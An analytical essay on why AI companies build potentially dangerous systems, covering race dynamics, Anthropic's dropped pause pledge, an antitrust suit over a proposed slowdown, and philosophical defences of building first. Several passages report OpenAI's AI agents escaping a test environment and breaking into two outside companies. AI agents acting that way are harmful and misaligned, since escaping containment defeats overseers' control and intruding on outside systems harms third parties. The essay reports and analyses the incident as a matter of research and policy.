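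These figures show why a pause would be expensive. A company that stopped training could keep selling its existing models, but it might lose customers to newer ones while still having to pay for chips. But Anthropic chose to order its chips. Its purchase commitments, which are one part of the total, rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion. A company that expects to race buys computing capacity years ahead and must then keep racing to pay for it.

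### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic is a good test of the competition view because former OpenAI employees founded it partly out of concern about safety. If such a company gives up a precaution and blames its rivals, carelessness is a less likely explanation.

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a more dangerous level of ability and it couldn't put adequate protections in place first. The promise applied regardless of what competitors did. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this promise.

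Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness. Some of the stronger safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that the highest standard of security against theft was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

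The company cited its rivals more openly in other explanations. An executive told *TIME*, in remarks quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also argued that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

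The race model predicts this reasoning, but it comes from a company defending an unpopular decision, and competition is only part of it. Ambiguous tests would also trouble a developer with no rivals, although that developer could wait for the laboratory results. Anthropic also changed the policy before it had reached the higher levels, so there is no record of what it would have lost by pausing. If most of the financial commitments came after the decision, they can't explain much of it, though they do make it harder to reverse.

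The policy's earlier history suggests that competition doesn't rule out caution altogether. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse on its own, at what it called reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy.

### The November statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a statement saying that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (The National, 2026) reported that the statement accused the company of warning about recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better versions of itself) while racing to achieve it first. The statement also accused Anthropic of undercutting its own safety pledges and lobbying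 for rules that served its interests. The physicist Max Tegmark, who signed the statement, said the company's leaders warned of extinction in public but privately boasted to investors that self-improvement was their competitive advantage.

The dropped pause was central to the complaint. According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, argued that a company cannot convincingly present itself as safe while weakening its earlier commitments. The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, but also Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development. People with such different views can agree that Anthropic has been inconsistent without agreeing that it should have paused.

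Anthropic and its critics agree that there is a race but disagree about whether the company is a reluctant participant. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, concluded that Anthropic would not slow frontier AI development by itself and expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve self-improvement. That supports the company's account of the pressure it faces. But Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* noted that the prospectus also described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, which may give the company an edge. A company that promotes this edge to investors wants to lead the race, even if it would prefer that there were no race.

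Under the race model, both accounts could be true, because sincere worry about safety can make a company race harder. A team that feels no enmity toward its rivals but believes they are more careless will still want to win, because it thinks a disaster is less likely if it does. It may then cut its own precautions to stay ahead.

### A call to slow down, and a lawsuit

If companies can't slow down alone, the obvious remedy is to slow down together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do this in an essay published on September 12, 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly responded favourably the same day.

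Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the competitors had illegally agreed to slow AI development. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, reported their argument that slower progress would reduce the value of their subscriptions. *'Violates antitrust laws'*, in Hindustan Times, added that the plaintiffs objected to the companies agreeing to slow down, not to a company deciding to do so on its own.

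Four executives praising an idea on the same day is weak evidence of a binding deal, and a complaint is only an allegation. But the suit shows that a developer may be sued if it arranges for everyone to slow down, and it may lose customers if it slows down alone. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. Altman replied that the companies needn't wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant these companies an exemption, because they could use it to stifle competition.

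The executives' support for slowing down doesn't prove that they want to. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) quoted experts who thought that calls for caution could bring the companies political influence and make them more attractive to investors. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay. The release was consistent with the essay, which said that pacing "does not mean halting model training", but it shows that the proposal had had little effect by then. However, OpenAI voluntarily paused training in the summer after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into two outside companies, so a frightening enough incident can evidently outweigh the fear of falling behind, at least for a while.

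### Belief in artificial general intelligence

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres offer a different explanation in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They argue that a family of ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, has led many organisations to treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a goal that needs no defence. AGI is a system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Followers of these ideologies hope that technology will radically improve humanity or fill the future with flourishing lives. Gebru and Torres trace these ideas to twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue that nobody can properly test the safety of a system with no defined purpose, and they urge researchers to build tools for specific tasks.

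This differs from the do-ability norm because believers in AGI don't build it merely because they can. Many began when nobody knew how to do it, and a researcher guided only by feasibility would have chosen something easier. They also often talk about consequences. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which suggests that he is interested in more than solving a puzzle. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the risk at more than 10% within ten years, according to LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026).

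People who believe this may keep building because they expect AGI to arrive anyway and want careful people to build it. Belief also helps explain the competition. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will transform the world. Without something like that assumption, coming second would be tolerable, as it is in most industries. In its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Such a promise makes sense only if OpenAI thought AGI mattered more than ordinary commercial success.

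However, showing where an idea came from doesn't show that it motivates the people who now work on it. Thousands of engineers may care more about their salaries or their colleagues than about humanity's distant future. People also need less ideology than they once did to expect very general AI. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, so an engineer there could come to expect it just from watching the models work. Gebru and Torres are most persuasive about why companies chose AGI as their goal. Competition may explain why companies hurry towards AGI, but they could have competed to build narrower products.

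### How culture and competition feed each other

A reasonable reply is that culture and competition strengthen each other. Companies in a race hire people who are eager to build, and those who can't accept the pace, like Coxon, leave. The people who remain find it normal to build quickly, which makes rivals more afraid of being overtaken.

A simple game shows why incentives alone may not explain risky research. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race in which two companies each choose a safe or an unsafe step in every round. Unsafe steps are 1.5 times as long as safe ones. The company that gets furthest wins a prize of 100 but may then lose everything, and each unsafe step it took makes that loss more likely.

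*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives the expected payoffs for companies that always play safe or always play unsafe. Suppose a winner who always played unsafe has a 70% chance of losing everything. Against a safe rival, playing safe earns 59 and playing unsafe earns about 36. Against an unsafe rival, playing safe earns 5.4 and playing unsafe earns about 20. Each company therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. This holds whenever the risk of losing everything is between about 52% and 92% for a winner who always played unsafe. Below that range, companies restricted to these two strategies end up playing unsafe, and above it they end up playing safe.

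In the middle range, the same prizes and dangers can lead to a safe industry or a reckless one, depending on what the companies expect of each other. A norm is a shared expectation, so this is where one could matter most. The experiments provide some evidence for both sides. *Falling Behind* found that players behaved less safely when they were behind, which is an effect of competition. But *Humans Are More Diverse* found that people's choices in the race varied more than those of leading AI models, which suggests that rules and prizes alone don't determine how people play. Neither experiment can show how executives behave with billions of dollars at stake.

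Company records could better separate the effects of competition from those of habit. If competition is the main driver, companies should test their models for longer when they have a comfortable lead and cut testing as rivals catch up. If testing times stay much the same whatever the lead, habit is a better explanation. A government waiver for safety discussions would be another test. Companies that had avoided slowing down only because they feared domestic rivals should then agree to do so fairly quickly, although fear of Chinese developers might still stop them.

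Comparing companies with different cultures under the same pressure would also help. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a retreat across several companies, which looks like the effect of a shared pressure. But OpenAI and Anthropic hardly have separate cultures, since former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and Coxon did research at both. A fairer comparison would include developers that recruit from elsewhere, and would check whether they drop the same safeguards when a rival overtakes them.

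## The view that building first is right

Many researchers reject the view, shared by critics of the do-ability norm and people who blame competition, that AI developers build dangerous systems too readily. They think scientists should usually build what they can, because building teaches them things they couldn't learn otherwise and because nobody is good at deciding in advance which research to stop. AI companies add that they need powerful systems to learn how to make them safe, and some policy scholars think society can control AI best at the point of use. These arguments justify different amounts of building, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

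### Programs as experiments

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, made the classic argument for building as a method when they received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Their lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975), described each new program as an experiment that researchers learn from by running it, measuring what it does and looking inside it.

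They thought building was necessary because they knew of no way to prove their main hypothesis by logic alone. The hypothesis was that any machine capable of general intelligence must be a "physical symbol system", roughly a machine that stores, creates and changes symbols, and that a large enough system of this kind could be organised to be intelligent. Researchers could test whether such machinery was sufficient for a task by building a program to do it. Early chess programs counted as successes if they played legally and with some sign of purpose, and within ten or fifteen years programs were competing with serious amateurs.

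Newell and Simon said that researchers had at first chosen their tasks almost at random. They saw this as a normal early stage in a science, like the years when biologists were matching germs to diseases before they knew what germs were, though a critic could take it as a sign of the do-ability norm. Newell and Simon also wanted the public to understand that scientists build programs to discover new phenomena, whether or not the programs have any economic use. If they were right, researchers often can't justify a system before they build it.

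However, modern AI doesn't fit Newell and Simon's assumption that programs are not black boxes. They said that because people design programs and can open them up, a few runs and a look at the code are enough to learn that a theorem prover's approach has failed. The developers of a language model design its training, but the training sets the parameters. Researchers can read every parameter and still not know how the model will respond to an unusual request. They therefore learn less from each experiment, and they may miss a dangerous ability that users later find.

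Experiments can also hurt people. Medical researchers learn about drugs by giving them to patients, but they need approval first. A theorem prover in 1975 could hardly harm anyone, but OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during a test. Newell and Simon give researchers a good reason to build a program when they want to know what it can do, but a much weaker reason to start with the largest version or to test it where it can reach other people's computers.

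### The freedom to choose problems

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought that science does best when nobody directs it. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he compared scientists to people working together on a giant jigsaw puzzle. If each helper takes a share of the pieces and works alone, few will fit together, but if they all work in sight of one another, each can respond whenever someone else places a piece. A manager who told everyone what to do would reduce the group's ability to that of one person.

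Polanyi advised scientists to choose problems that are neither too hard nor too easy for them, which are the ones that will excite them most. Weizenbaum distrusted that excitement in programmers, but Polanyi thought it led scientists to the work they could do best. Scientists also had to satisfy their colleagues that a result was plausible, valuable to science and original, but Polanyi did not include benefit to society among these standards.

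Polanyi left it out because he thought nobody could predict such benefits. In January 1945 he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC programme where someone asked them about the technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of any, although Einstein had published the theory forty years earlier. The atomic bomb exploded within months, and Polanyi regarded the bomb as an application of the theory. He concluded: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it."

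But by January 1945 the physicists at Los Alamos knew they were building an atomic bomb. Polanyi and Russell didn't know because the project was secret. Einstein could not have foreseen the bomb when he began his work, but the results of research become easier to predict as it gets closer to use. The bomb also came from a centrally directed programme, so it is an odd example to use in arguing that directing research achieves little.

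Polanyi's other evidence came from a British attempt to plan research. In 1945 the body that funded universities asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to list neglected subjects. The society's committees produced vague lists that had almost no effect. They recommended a strong school of analytical chemistry, for example, but Polanyi, a chemistry professor at Manchester, never heard about the recommendation from his university. This shows that lists don't steer research if nobody has to act on them. A funder that refused to pay for certain projects would have had more influence.

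Polanyi's argument applies even less well to AI companies, because he deliberately excluded industrial and government laboratories from it. As Márta Fehér explains, he separated pure science, which seeks truth for its own sake, from applied science, which serves practical purposes. That distinction is hard to draw in technoscience, where the same model can be both a discovery and a product. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, thinks Polanyi's main conclusions should be moderated but takes seriously his warnings about economic influence on science. Those warnings apply as much to a company that chooses research for its revenue as to a government planner.

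The physicist Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who had taught Oppenheimer at Harvard, held that understanding nature demands everything a person has, so scientists can accept no artificial limits on their tools or subjects. *Time* quoted him in 1948 as saying of the atomic bomb, "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there."

The best-known reply is *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (Douglas 2003), in which the philosopher of science Heather Douglas argued that scientists have the same duty as everyone else to avoid recklessness and negligence. People are reckless when they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent when they create one without realising it but should have known better. Suppose someone burns the brush off a field in a dry summer and the fire spreads. They were reckless if they knew it might spread and lit it anyway, and negligent if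 they never thought about how to control it. They are to blame in both cases, although they only wanted to clear the field.

Some jobs do release people from ordinary duties. Defence lawyers don't have to report a client's past crimes, but only because the legal system gives other people the job of uncovering them. Douglas pointed out that nobody has the equivalent job in science. To fully take over scientists' duty to think about consequences, an overseer would have to follow each project throughout and be able to change any decision, which would destroy the freedom Bridgman wanted to protect. Scientists who want to keep control of their work therefore have to think about its consequences themselves.

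The people building a technology are often the only ones who can assess its dangers. Before the first atomic test, Hans Bethe, a physicist on the project, investigated whether the explosion could start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone, and concluded that it could not. Outsiders would have been unlikely to think of the danger, let alone rule it out.

*Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science* (Jalloh, 2024) defends Bridgman but accepts that the physicists had to consider whether the test would destroy the world. On Jalloh's reading, Bridgman saw science as an individual's commitment to intellectual integrity, which leaves no room for outside moral or political values when a scientist investigates and evaluates theories. This is plausible for weighing evidence, since a physicist shouldn't reject a true result because it might lead to a weapon. But training a model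 and releasing it to the public are actions that affect other people, and a rule about how to judge theories doesn't justify ignoring those effects.

Douglas's duty covers only harm that scientists could reasonably foresee, so she would not blame Einstein for the bomb. She would expect more from the developers of a program that designs medicines by avoiding toxic molecules, because they can easily foresee that someone might use it to search for poisons. She still thought that the vast majority of research should continue, sometimes with changes in how scientists do it, and that a case for forbidding research is very hard to make. In a later paper, *Scientific freedom and social responsibility* (2021), she observed that recent statements of scientists' duties tie the freedom to do research to social responsibility, whereas people once saw the two as opposed. Her argument is incompatible with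 the do-ability norm because it requires researchers to weigh risks, but it leaves them free to build most of what they want.

### Studying safety in capable systems

AI companies defend building with an argument that Polanyi didn't need: nobody can make powerful AI safe without having powerful AI to study.

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued for releasing a series of gradually more powerful systems. It said it would learn from each release how people use and misuse its models. The public and governments would also have time to adapt while the stakes were fairly low, which they would not have if a company worked in private and then released something far more powerful. OpenAI also worried about a "compute overhang". If developers stopped while chips kept improving and piling up, somebody could later use them all at once to make a sudden leap. The company said it would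 change its plans if the harm from releases came to outweigh the benefits.

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic's argument was more about research than release. Anthropic expected some of the most serious problems to appear only in systems close to human ability. For example, researchers can't learn much about how to stop a model from deceiving its testers if the model is too weak to deceive anyone. Some safety methods also need a capable model. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI", a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, which weak models do badly.

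Anthropic recognised that building powerful systems to study them could speed up the development it feared. It said it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing it, by which time the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

The objection to both companies is that safety work often makes AI more useful, and so speeds up development. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, developers ask people which of a model's answers are better and then train the model to produce answers people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in 2017, partly to teach a system goals that nobody can write down exactly. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained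 this way to those of the company's earlier GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. OpenAI used the method in ChatGPT, whose success drew competitors and investors into the field.

Other safety research can have similar effects. A tool that shows researchers why a model fails also helps them build a better one. A model that reliably does what its user wants is safer in most people's hands, but it could also help an engineer who wants to build a more dangerous model.

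Gradual release can also fail to give society time to adapt, because each release may bring the next one forward. The overhang argument has a similar weakness. Chipmakers build factories because AI companies buy their chips, and AI companies can afford the chips because they sell AI or expect to. If AI companies all stopped training larger models, the stockpile of chips would probably grow more slowly too.

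The companies are still right that researchers can't study some dangers in weak systems. But safety researchers can study a capable model without their own employer training the next one, and they could spend years on models that already exist. Anthropic also disclosed that a small share of its research computing goes to safety work, which makes it hard to see the whole programme as a means of studying safety. That share may understate the benefit, since safety researchers can use models that the rest of the computing helped to produce. But a company that built models mainly to study safety would probably pause when its safety researchers fell behind, because they would already have more than enough to study.

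### Controlling AI where people use it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University don't think safety depends mainly on the people who invent AI systems. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained under human control. They distinguish invention (developing new methods, such as language models), innovation (turning those methods into products) and adoption (deciding to use the products). An invention mainly affects society only after the later steps, which Narayanan and Kapoor expected to take decades. Laws, professional standards and ordinary caution can shape each step.

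On this view, researchers don't have to settle in advance whether an invention will be good for the world, and they probably couldn't. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that most observers were surprised when flattering chatbots harmed some people. Such effects come from complicated interactions between people and technology, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. This unpredictability is half of the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to steer when its effects are least known.

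Misuse is a harder case, because a criminal doesn't have to wait for a hospital or a bank to reorganise itself around AI. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their answer is resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. When worms began spreading across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and improved how they issued fixes, while governments left access to computers unrestricted. Freely available tools have for years found software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders have gained from them because they know their own systems better than attackers do.

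The same reasoning applies to biological weapons. An attacker who gets advice from a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can make those harder to obtain, for example by requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and this works whether or not the attacker used AI. Developers often can't recognise misuse from a model's inputs and outputs alone. As *AI safety is not a model property* points out, the same persuasive email can be used for marketing or fraud.

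Kapoor and Narayanan also think that attempts to keep dangerous abilities from spreading will fail. Like Joy, they contrast new technology with nuclear weapons, which need scarce materials such as enriched uranium, and they estimate that publicly available AI systems are at most a few months behind the best ones. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, explains that a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox, quickly becomes cheaper to reach after someone first achieves it, as if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. To keep restricting that ability, a government would have to control more and more research and publication.

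By November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were describing AI in stronger terms. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still think people and organisations will set the pace of social change. They treat training models to behave well as one defence among many. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central.

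That neglect is a serious problem for anyone who uses Kapoor and Narayanan's work to justify building first. They consider systems such as schools, hospitals and power grids poorly defended. They describe the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming, partly because so many agencies and legislators would have to cooperate. If the defences are not ready, building first means taking the risk now and hoping that institutions catch up.

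Other critics argue that some systems are dangerous before anyone adopts them. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Kapoor and Narayanan were replying, thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it develops abilities that even its makers don't expect. That could justify restricting what companies release. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) rejects the premise that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. Rules about customers would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from escaping during a test. They also would not stop someone from stealing a model that a company had decided not to release, or stop the company from using that model privately to build a more powerful one.

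Kapoor and Narayanan can accept some of this. They say that testing models before release, if governments do it well, could give defenders time to prepare, and that limiting access may help in the short run. So they and their critics disagree mainly about how much a few extra months would help. That may be enough time to repair the software on a power grid, but it is too little to develop and distribute a vaccine against an engineered virus. The case for relying on resilience is therefore stronger for systems that help people find software flaws than for systems that help them make pathogens.

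### The cost of not building

Holding back a technology can also do harm, although the people harmed may never know what they missed. Breast cancer screening provides unusually good evidence of this. In a Swedish trial called MASAI, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the highest-risk scans, and one read the rest.

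In a trial reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. The false alarm rate was almost the same, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. At those rates, a country that screened a million women without AI would miss about 1,400 cancers that it could have found. Some of those cancers might never have caused harm, and the trial has not shown that AI screening saves lives. In 2026 the researchers reported slightly fewer cancers appearing between screenings in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), but a difference that small could be due to chance.

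A general rule against building medical AI would have denied these women a real benefit. But the program only reads mammograms, so its developers could say what it was for and doctors could test it against the existing method. Someone who wanted researchers to give a reason beyond feasibility could easily have approved it. The trial is much weaker evidence for building general systems whose uses nobody has specified, though such systems may have larger medical benefits.

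How much harm a delay does also depends on what is holding the benefits back. Kapoor and colleagues discuss the hope that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and the reply that new drugs would still need years of clinical trials. They want people to ask how to make the trials faster. If they are right that trials are the bottleneck, delaying a new model by six months might do patients very little harm, because drugs found with it would spend far longer in testing. The program tested in the MASAI trial already existed when enrollment began in 2021, but the trial did not report on cancers diagnosed between screenings until 2026.

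## How machine learning rewards what can be built

What conferences publish and what employers hire for probably influence a young researcher's choice of project more than Polanyi's or Newell and Simon's defenses of building. Machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, mostly rewards systems that work. These rewards could sustain a do-ability norm even among researchers who would reject it if asked.

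### When only a working program counted

Philip Agre earned a PhD at MIT's AI laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre (1997) recalled that AI researchers organised their methods, language and values around making systems work. They counted a working system as a result and a promising way of building one as an idea, and they told the history of AI mainly as a sequence of programs.

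Agre often heard that nobody should criticise a colleague's work except by showing that another system did better on the same problem. Writing detailed accounts of chores such as washing dishes had helped lead him to doubt the standard theory that people act by making plans and carrying them out. Colleagues told him that if his alternative was so good, he should use it to write better programs, and then everybody would believe him. He and a fellow student, David Chapman, developed a program called Pengi, which played a video game by improvising. Other researchers cited it often, but Agre thought this was partly because the US military had just become interested in autonomous battlefield robots.

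This custom made ethical criticism difficult, because someone who thinks nobody should build a certain system can't make that point by building a better one. Agre argued that a field with room for critical reflection also makes moral discussion legitimate, and that many valuable criticisms will go unpublished if every paper has to end in a new working system. On this account, if arguments against building don't count as research, the effect is the same as if researchers believed they ought to build whatever is feasible.

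Agre's laboratory also comes fairly close to the test case of researchers who have money and no competitor about to catch up. For more than twenty years, military agencies paid for the main AI laboratories and gave them remarkably little detailed direction. A foundation that supported military research paid for five years of Agre's graduate education and knowingly funded several students who opposed militarism. Agre didn't think AI was independent of the military, because researchers and funders shared a view of the world as one large technical system. Still, commercial rivalry can't explain why these researchers accepted only working programs.

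But this is the memoir of one man who left the field after trying to reform it, and he warned readers that his understanding was retrospective. A rule that only built things count also differs from a rule that people should build whatever they can. A laboratory could follow the first rule strictly and still turn down a dangerous program. Agre wanted researchers to keep building, which he considered an important way to learn, and to examine the assumptions behind their systems as they built. *Making AI Philosophical Again* (Masis, 2025) describes this proposal as treating AI as a mathematical form of philosophy as well as a kind of engineering.

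From the mid-1980s, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe did fieldwork in American laboratories that built expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgment. In *The Construction of Work in Artificial Intelligence* (1993), she reported that the researchers described their work as building systems and writing code. She saw them spend much of their time on other tasks, such as meetings and keeping the laboratory running, but they tended not to regard these as real work. Forsythe called this habit "deleting the social".

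If researchers also don't count thinking about the people a system will affect as real work, they can all easily leave it to somebody else. Forsythe's evidence doesn't depend on an insider's memory, but she studied only a few laboratories, before machine learning dominated AI.

### Shared data and a single score

Machine learning later adopted a more exact way to decide whether a system works. The statistician David Donoho, in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), calls it the common task framework and credits it with much of the field's success. The organisers of a task publish examples for training and keep others secret as a held-out test, so that nobody can do well by memorising the answers. Competitors build programs from the training data, and a referee runs each program on the secret examples and reports a score.

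Donoho, drawing on the linguist Mark Liberman, traces the method to speech and translation research that the US defence research agency DARPA funded in the 1980s. Funders had become suspicious because earlier researchers had delivered far less than they promised. A score on hidden data was hard to fake, so the method began as a restraint on people who wanted money to build things.

Suppose the task is to recognise people on video by the way they walk. The best program correctly identifies the person in 90.5% of the 10,000 test clips. Anybody with the training data and a few chips can try to beat that score.

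In Fujimura's terms, this makes the problem do-able at all three levels. At the bench, the student already has the data and knows what counts as success. The laboratory needs only standard equipment, at least while the models are small. In the wider social world, reviewers understand what it means to beat 90.5%. The cancer researchers who joined the oncogene bandwagon had a similar package of standard techniques and willing audiences.

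But one number leaves out a great deal. To begin with, it is less exact than it looks. The standard error, which measures how much a score varies by chance with the choice of test clips, is

√(0.905 × 0.095 / 10,000) ≈ 0.3 percentage points.

A new program that narrowly outscores an old one may well have been lucky, unless the two make nearly all the same mistakes. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), who call for failed methods to be published, cite an analysis of Kaggle competitions, which are public machine learning contests. In several of them, the winner's improvement was smaller than the noise in the evaluation.

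A high score also doesn't show that a program is useful. Karl and colleagues describe a review that found 2,212 studies of programs for detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course. The reviewers examined the 62 most promising studies and judged that none of the programs was fit for clinical use. And a program that recognises people by their walk would get the same score whether a hospital used it to monitor patients or a government used it to find masked protesters.

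People who design a benchmark decide that its task is worth doing well. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue in *Making Intelligence* that this is partly an ethical choice, and they compare benchmarks to IQ tests. The first IQ test, in 1905, was meant to identify pupils with learning difficulties, and Britain later used intelligence tests to sort children into more and less academic schooling. Psychologists could make such a test more reliable without settling whether anyone should sort children that way. Similarly, researchers can compete on a benchmark without settling whether its task is worth doing well, because somebody else chose it.

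In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), Bernard Koch and David Peterson argue that benchmarks also narrowed the field. By their account, AI researchers once judged progress through peer review and arguments about theory. After funding shrank in the 1980s, the US government steered the field towards measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest. Benchmark scores made it easy to bring in new people and see which methods worked best, but gave researchers little reason to explore anything except ever larger versions of the winning method, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers.

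If Koch and Peterson are right, the norm and the money are hard to separate even historically, because funders helped create the standard by which researchers now judge one another. Their history also complicates the critics' charge, because benchmark culture rewards researchers for beating the best existing score, which is already a form of competition. A new, interesting and feasible system that scores lower brings its makers very little reward, and Karl and colleagues say researchers may quickly abandon it.

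### One paper from idea to acceptance

A hypothetical paper shows when someone might raise a question about harm. A doctoral student wants to beat 90.5% at recognising people by their walk. The supervisor asks whether the method is new, whether the group has enough chips and whether the student can finish before the conference deadline. Stopping at this point would waste the least work, since nothing has been built yet. A thoughtful supervisor might also ask who would use the program, but no form requires the question and the student can meet the deadline without an answer.

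The student downloads the training clips. If the student filmed volunteers instead, the university's ethics board would check that they had consented and that the filming was safe. It would probably not ask about the people the finished program might identify. Under US federal rules, such boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the research as research risks.

The first version scores 89.9%, and the supervisor suggests dropping the project because of the score. So research groups do abandon feasible projects, though here the reason is performance. After two months of adjustments, the program reaches 91.2%, and the student starts writing the paper. The conference may ask for a broader impact statement, a passage on the work's possible effects on society. The student writes it in the last week, when the program already works and both student and supervisor need the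 publication.

Conference guidelines tell reviewers to judge a paper's significance, relevance and novelty. According to Karl and colleagues, performance has become an easily measured substitute for a paper's worth, though reviewers don't ignore the guidelines. They admit at the start of their position paper that they have had papers rejected for uncompetitive results, so they may be overstating the problem, but they also point to workshops for failed methods as signs of improvement.

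A reviewer can raise concerns about surveillance. At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, the ethics review that Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li describe covers potential uses as well as the treatment of human subjects. Ethics reviewers might get the student to discuss surveillance more fully, and the conference could reject the paper. But the student could still post the paper and the program online.

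Several people in this story could have asked about harm, and the question could come up late without anyone being callous. The supervisor could easily have stopped the work but had no duty to ask about harm. The reviewers did have that duty, but only after the program had been built.

### Research that companies "wouldn't do"

Universities have fewer chips than companies, so their researchers can no longer work on many benchmark problems. In *Choose Your Weapon: Survival Strategies for Depressed AI Academics* (2023), Julian Togelius and Georgios Yannakakis, two professors who work on AI and video games, advise colleagues on this problem. They mention a program that learned to craft a diamond pickaxe in the game Minecraft. Training it took 720 chips nine days, and that single experiment cost a few hundred thousand dollars. They point out that even the most prestigious public grants couldn't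 support spending on that scale.

Much of their advice is harmless or even helpful to safety, such as using smaller models, working on neglected problems, and studying or trying to break models that companies have already published. But one section recommends doing things with "bad optics". The professors argue that large companies avoid anything that might damage their reputations, whereas an academic with tenure, or with no position at all, has nothing to lose. They therefore advise academics who can't match the companies' resources to "do the research they wouldn't do".

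The professors add that they are "in no way arguing that you should do research that is unethical". They say that the engineers, publicity departments, ethics committees and directors of rich technology companies hold a particular set of values, and that other people may reasonably object to different things. Their example is a writing assistant that completes sentences in the style of Chuck Tingle, an author of absurd erotic satire. The project was a way to question the "neutral" English that such assistants usually favour, and it seems unlikely to cause large-scale harm.

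The caveat seems sincere, and a company's embarrassment is a poor guide to what is dangerous. But a company may refuse a project because it is dangerous or because it would look bad, and an outsider often can't tell which. If researchers treat every refusal as an opportunity, a company that turns down dangerous work makes that work more attractive to somebody else. The professors leave the decision to each researcher's conscience, within the law, and don't suggest asking anyone why the company held back.

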